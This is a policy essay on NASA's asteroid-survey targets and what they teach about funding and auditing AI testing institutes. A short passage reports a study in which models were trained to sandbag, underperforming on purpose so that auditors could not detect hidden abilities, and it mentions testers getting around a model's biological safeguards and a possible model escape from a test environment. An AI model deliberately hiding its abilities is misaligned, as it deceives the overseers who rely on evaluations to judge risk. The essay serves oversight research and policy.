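Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. In 1998 Congress set NASA a target of finding 90% of those at least one kilometre across within ten years. *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a National Research Council review that Congress requested, reported that many experts consider one kilometre the smallest size that could cause global devastation. By early 2010 astronomers had found nearly 85% of an estimated 940 such objects, and the review reported that none of those found threatened to hit Earth within a century. NASA reached 90% around the end of that year, about two years late, on a budget of roughly $4 million a year.

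In 2005 Congress set NASA the harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region. The authorization act that set the target provided no money, and the National Research Council found that for the next five years the administration requested no new funds for the search and Congress appropriated none. NASA missed the deadline. By April 2025 it had found about 45% of these objects, up from 24% in September 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

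Funding did eventually increase, but probably not mainly because of the target. The budget for asteroid defence grew from $3.7 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, $40 million in 2014 and more than $150 million in 2019. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) links the first two large increases to NASA's plans to send astronauts to an asteroid, which required finding a suitable one first. Congress then began paying for a test of asteroid deflection, probably in part because the Maryland laboratory that managed it had no other planetary mission to work on. The White House had already settled its request for the 2014 increase when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people.

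The target gave auditors a standard to apply. In 2020 NASA's inspector general recommended that the agency ask Congress for the money to meet the target. NASA agreed and later committed funds to a space telescope called NEO Surveyor.

### The telescope meant to meet the target

NEO Surveyor will detect asteroids by their heat. It should find dark ones, and some approaching from the direction of the Sun, which telescopes on the ground struggle to see. Bruce Betts of The Planetary Society, an advocacy group, told ABC News that NASA had missed its target mainly for lack of sensitive enough telescopes (*Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress*, 2026).

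In 2022 the administration requested only $39.9 million for the project and a two-year delay, according to Bloomberg Government's *NASA Plans Cuts, Delay for Mission to Find Dangerous Asteroids*. Congress passed a law calling for the telescope to be ready by March 2026, or as soon as practicable, but did not appropriate enough money to meet that date. The project received $90 million for fiscal 2023, about half of what NASA had expected it to need. The estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion, and NASA moved the launch deadline to June 2028.

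Work on the telescope has since gone better. *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports that witnesses told a House hearing it was ahead of schedule and should launch in late 2027. The columnist Leonard David gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. NASA (2026) announced in October 2026 that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready.

NASA expects the telescope to take 10 to 12 years to reach 90%, so if it launches in late 2027, the agency would meet its 2020 target between 2037 and 2039. Without the telescope, NASA would probably not meet the target until about 2048 at the recent rate of discovery.

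### Calculating the danger that remains

Astronomers estimate the total number of asteroids from how often their surveys find new ones and how often they see known ones again. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) cites three estimates of the share found so far: 38%, 47% and 55%. Astronomers had found 10,502 by mid-2023, so the total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. The progress that NASA reports to Congress therefore depends partly on which model it uses.

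Nugent and colleagues then calculated how often such an object hits Earth. They simulated five million of them for 150 years, and three hit. Each object's yearly chance of hitting is therefore 3 / (5,000,000 × 150), or four in a billion. They multiplied this by an estimated 22,800 objects to get a chance of 0.0091% a year, which means one impact in about 11,000 years. Three hits is a small number to rely on, since two would have given about 17,000 years and four about 8,000. Two other recent studies estimated the average interval between impacts at around 25,000 years.

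None of the objects already found has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. If 46% of the total is known and safe, the undiscovered objects should produce one impact in about 20,000 years. A 2003 study for NASA called the risk from these undiscovered objects the residual risk, and noted that a catalogue gives warning of the hazard but doesn't remove it.

To estimate deaths, researchers also need to know how fast the objects travel, how large they are and where they might land. They simulate many impacts at random places, because a 150-metre asteroid might kill nobody if it fell in an ocean but many people if it fell on a city. In 2010 the National Research Council cited an average of slightly under 100 deaths a year worldwide. It compared spending on the risk to an insurance premium and left political leaders to decide how much to spend.

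About four of those deaths would be American, and preventing them would be worth some $40 million a year at $10 million a life. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* puts the cost of the American programme at about $200 million a year. On these figures, the programme fails a cost-benefit test that counts only American lives and looks at one year at a time. A fairer test would be more favourable, because a known orbit remains useful for decades and an impact would also destroy property. It would still have to allow for the chance that an attempt to deflect an asteroid fails.

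### Tests and audits of asteroid defence

In September 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The collision changed the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by 33 minutes. NASA and the federal disaster agency have rehearsed the response to an asteroid impact five times since 2013 and published the problems they found.

A real warning came in January 2025, when the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in 2032 rose above 1%. NASA's rules, which did not exist in 2014, require it to alert the rest of the government at that point if the object is more than ten metres across. Further observations soon reduced the estimate to a negligible level.

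In May 2025 the NASA Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in the management of the planetary defence programme. Only one full-time civil servant oversaw the office, whose strategy had eight goals and 42 action items. Officials had little or no means of measuring progress on four of the goals. The auditors praised the 90% target for its clear measure and date, and contrasted it with a promise to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation on NEO preparation".

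NASA's policy office drafted a critical review in 2023 but never released it, because the office expected resistance from senior managers. An agency's internal reviewers may be as competent as outside auditors, but they have less freedom to publish bad news.

### What carries over to AI and pathogens

A legislature could copy much of this for other technologies. It could set a target with a date and, as Congress did for asteroids in 2022, require annual reports until the agency meets the target. It could also order tests of readiness. In one test of DNA screening, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A legislature could fund better screening, then repeat the test to see whether fewer suppliers send the fragments.

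But asteroids are unusually easy to plan for. An asteroid does not react when someone builds a telescope, whereas a person who wants to make a dangerous virus can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. Nobody can estimate how many dangerous viruses people might design, so an agency could not tell whether it had found 90% of them. An asteroid's orbit usually stays predictable for decades, but a test of an AI model goes out of date when the company replaces the model.

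Estimates of the asteroid danger have also been stable. Nugent and colleagues quote a 1958 calculation that implies one impact in about 22,000 years, which is within the range of recent estimates. They infer that the undiscovered asteroids are probably much like the known ones. AI forecasters cannot assume that future models will be much like current ones, and many of them misjudged the technology within three years.

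A target can also draw attention away from whatever it leaves out. In 2017 a panel advising NASA kept the 140-metre threshold because finding asteroids above that size early would eliminate most of the risk of an impact without warning. The threshold excludes objects like the Chelyabinsk meteor, which was 18 metres across, and one between 60 and 130 metres across that astronomers discovered in July 2019, on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit. An AI institute with a target for tests on biological weapons might similarly neglect a danger that nobody had listed when the legislature set the target.

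### The dispute over the year-2000 bug

Programmers used to save computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many systems would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent years finding and repairing these programs. The US Commerce Department estimated that the work would cost Americans about $100 billion, including roughly $8.5 billion for the federal government. A widely quoted forecast of the worldwide cost was $300 billion to $600 billion.

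Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Sceptics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent much less than the United States and also avoided serious problems. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary, and that many organisations could have waited and repaired whatever broke.

The Y2K bug was real, however. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers had also found many faults beforehand by setting computers' clocks forward. Those test results are better evidence than a quiet New Year, because they show what would have failed without repairs.

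The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks because some of the countries that spent little relied less on computers. They also used software that American companies had already repaired for customers elsewhere, and those that started late could copy other people's methods. Their experience suggests that the last part of American spending, such as repeated checks on unimportant equipment, bought little, but it doesn't show that the first repairs to banks and benefit systems were a waste. To settle the question, auditors would have needed a record of which systems failed the clock tests, how much harm each failure would have done, and what each repair cost.

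The same problem would affect a comparison between Britain and a country with no AI testing institute, because people in both countries use many of the same models. If AISI finds a flaw in a model and its developer fixes it for everyone, the other country benefits without paying, and AISI would wrongly appear to have achieved nothing.

### How AI testing bodies could show their value

Ministers have said more about how they will measure economic growth than about how they will judge AI testing. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote to the Commons science committee about measuring her department's success. For life sciences, Kendall (2025) proposed to count the British companies worth more than £10 billion, among other measures. For trust in technology, she promised to evaluate the Online Safety Act and monitor the number and cost of cyberattacks, but did not propose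 a measure for AI testing. The benefits of investing in science and technology can take decades to appear, as she warned, but a committee can't wait that long to decide on AISI's next budget.

In the United States, NIST forecasts how many test reports CAISI will publish, a number that measures activity more than safety. Obernolte's bill would require CAISI to report on its own measures of success, so the centre would help choose the standard Congress uses to judge it.

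In March 2024 Britain's National Audit Office reported on how government departments were adopting AI, and the American GAO has assessed the risks of generative AI. The best-known audits of AI, such as these, do not address whether AISI or CAISI makes anyone safer. A committee that wanted to know could ask the same auditors to examine the measures below.

| Measure | What it would help show | How it could mislead |
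|---|---|---|
| Share of the most capable models tested before release | Whether companies cooperate | A hurried test counts as much as a thorough one |
| Share of deliberately planted flaws that testers find | Whether the tests work | Real flaws may be harder to find |
| Serious flaws that a company fixes, confirmed by a second test | Whether findings lead to action | The company might have fixed them anyway |
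| Hours that skilled testers need to get past a model's safeguards | Whether safeguards are improving | Criminals may find quicker methods |
| Decisions that a company, minister or regulator changed because of a test | Whether anyone uses the results | Officials may credit a test for a choice they had already made |

AISI has published some evidence of the fourth kind. In December 2025 it reported that its testers needed about 40 times as long to find a general way around one model's biological safeguards as they had for a model released six months earlier. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the improvement was due to AISI rather than the company.

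A committee would probably learn the most from planting flaws, because the auditor knows the right answer. AISI researchers and their partners tried this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained some models to hide their abilities by doing badly on purpose, and another team could not reliably identify them. A committee should therefore be cautious about any report that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The result is also a reason to pay for better tests, and a later audit could check whether the money had improved them.

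### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a programme or a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters have to make their case again, which is useful when a danger has faded or a test has stopped working. But a programme can also end because legislators ran out of time.

The American programme for protecting dangerous chemicals from terrorists lapsed without a majority in either chamber of Congress ever deciding that it had failed. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the law expired. Federal inspectors lost the power to check about 3,200 high-risk sites, although more than a third of their earlier inspections had found at least one gap in security. The programme was still closed two years later.

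CAISI would face a similar risk under Obernolte's bill, because its legal basis would end after five years. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring an independent evaluation a year before the deadline and guaranteeing a vote in both chambers. It could also let the centre continue at its existing size until the vote.

### Staged funding

With staged funding, a project must pass a review before it gets money for the next stage. NASA manages its spacecraft this way. NEO Surveyor passed one review in May 2021, when NASA expected it to cost just under $1 billion, and another in November 2022. In February 2025 it passed a third, where an independent board confirmed that the design met its technical requirements.

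The reviews worked as intended, but funding lagged behind them. Because of the shortage, NASA postponed work on the spacecraft and had to renegotiate contracts at an extra cost of $136 million. Funding a project in stages protects taxpayers from paying for a bad one, but it can make a good one more expensive if the next payment is uncertain. A legislature can avoid this by setting the money aside at the start and releasing it when the reviewers are satisfied.

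A legislature could pay an AI testing body first to build its tests, then make the next payment once the body has found an agreed share of planted flaws. An outside auditor should choose the flaws, because a testing body that chose its own could make them easy to find.

### Triggers for raising or ending spending

A trigger changes spending when a defined event occurs. In 2017 the World Bank created an insurance scheme to send poor countries money quickly in an epidemic. The insurance would pay out for Ebola only if, among other conditions, at least 20 people died in a second country. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, almost all of them in that country, so the insurance paid nothing. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but not until April 2020, when the virus had spread around the world. The Bank did not renew the scheme.

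The conditions were strict partly because investors stood to lose money when the scheme paid out and wanted a rule that nobody could dispute. A legislature can use a looser rule if the trigger only forces a decision. NASA's 1% threshold, for example, requires officials to tell the government about an asteroid but leaves the response open. For AI, a confirmed escape of a model from a test environment could require the minister to bring a revised budget to the responsible committee within a month.

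Triggers for cutting a programme should be based on its work. A committee might plan to close or replace an AI testing body if it failed two planted-flaw tests in a row, or if no company or regulator had acted on its findings for three years. Years without a disaster would be a poor trigger, because the programme might be the reason for them. Asteroid hunters can expect their work to shrink as they run out of large objects to find. AI testers can't expect this while companies keep releasing new models, so their legislature will have to set a date for the next review and keep to it.
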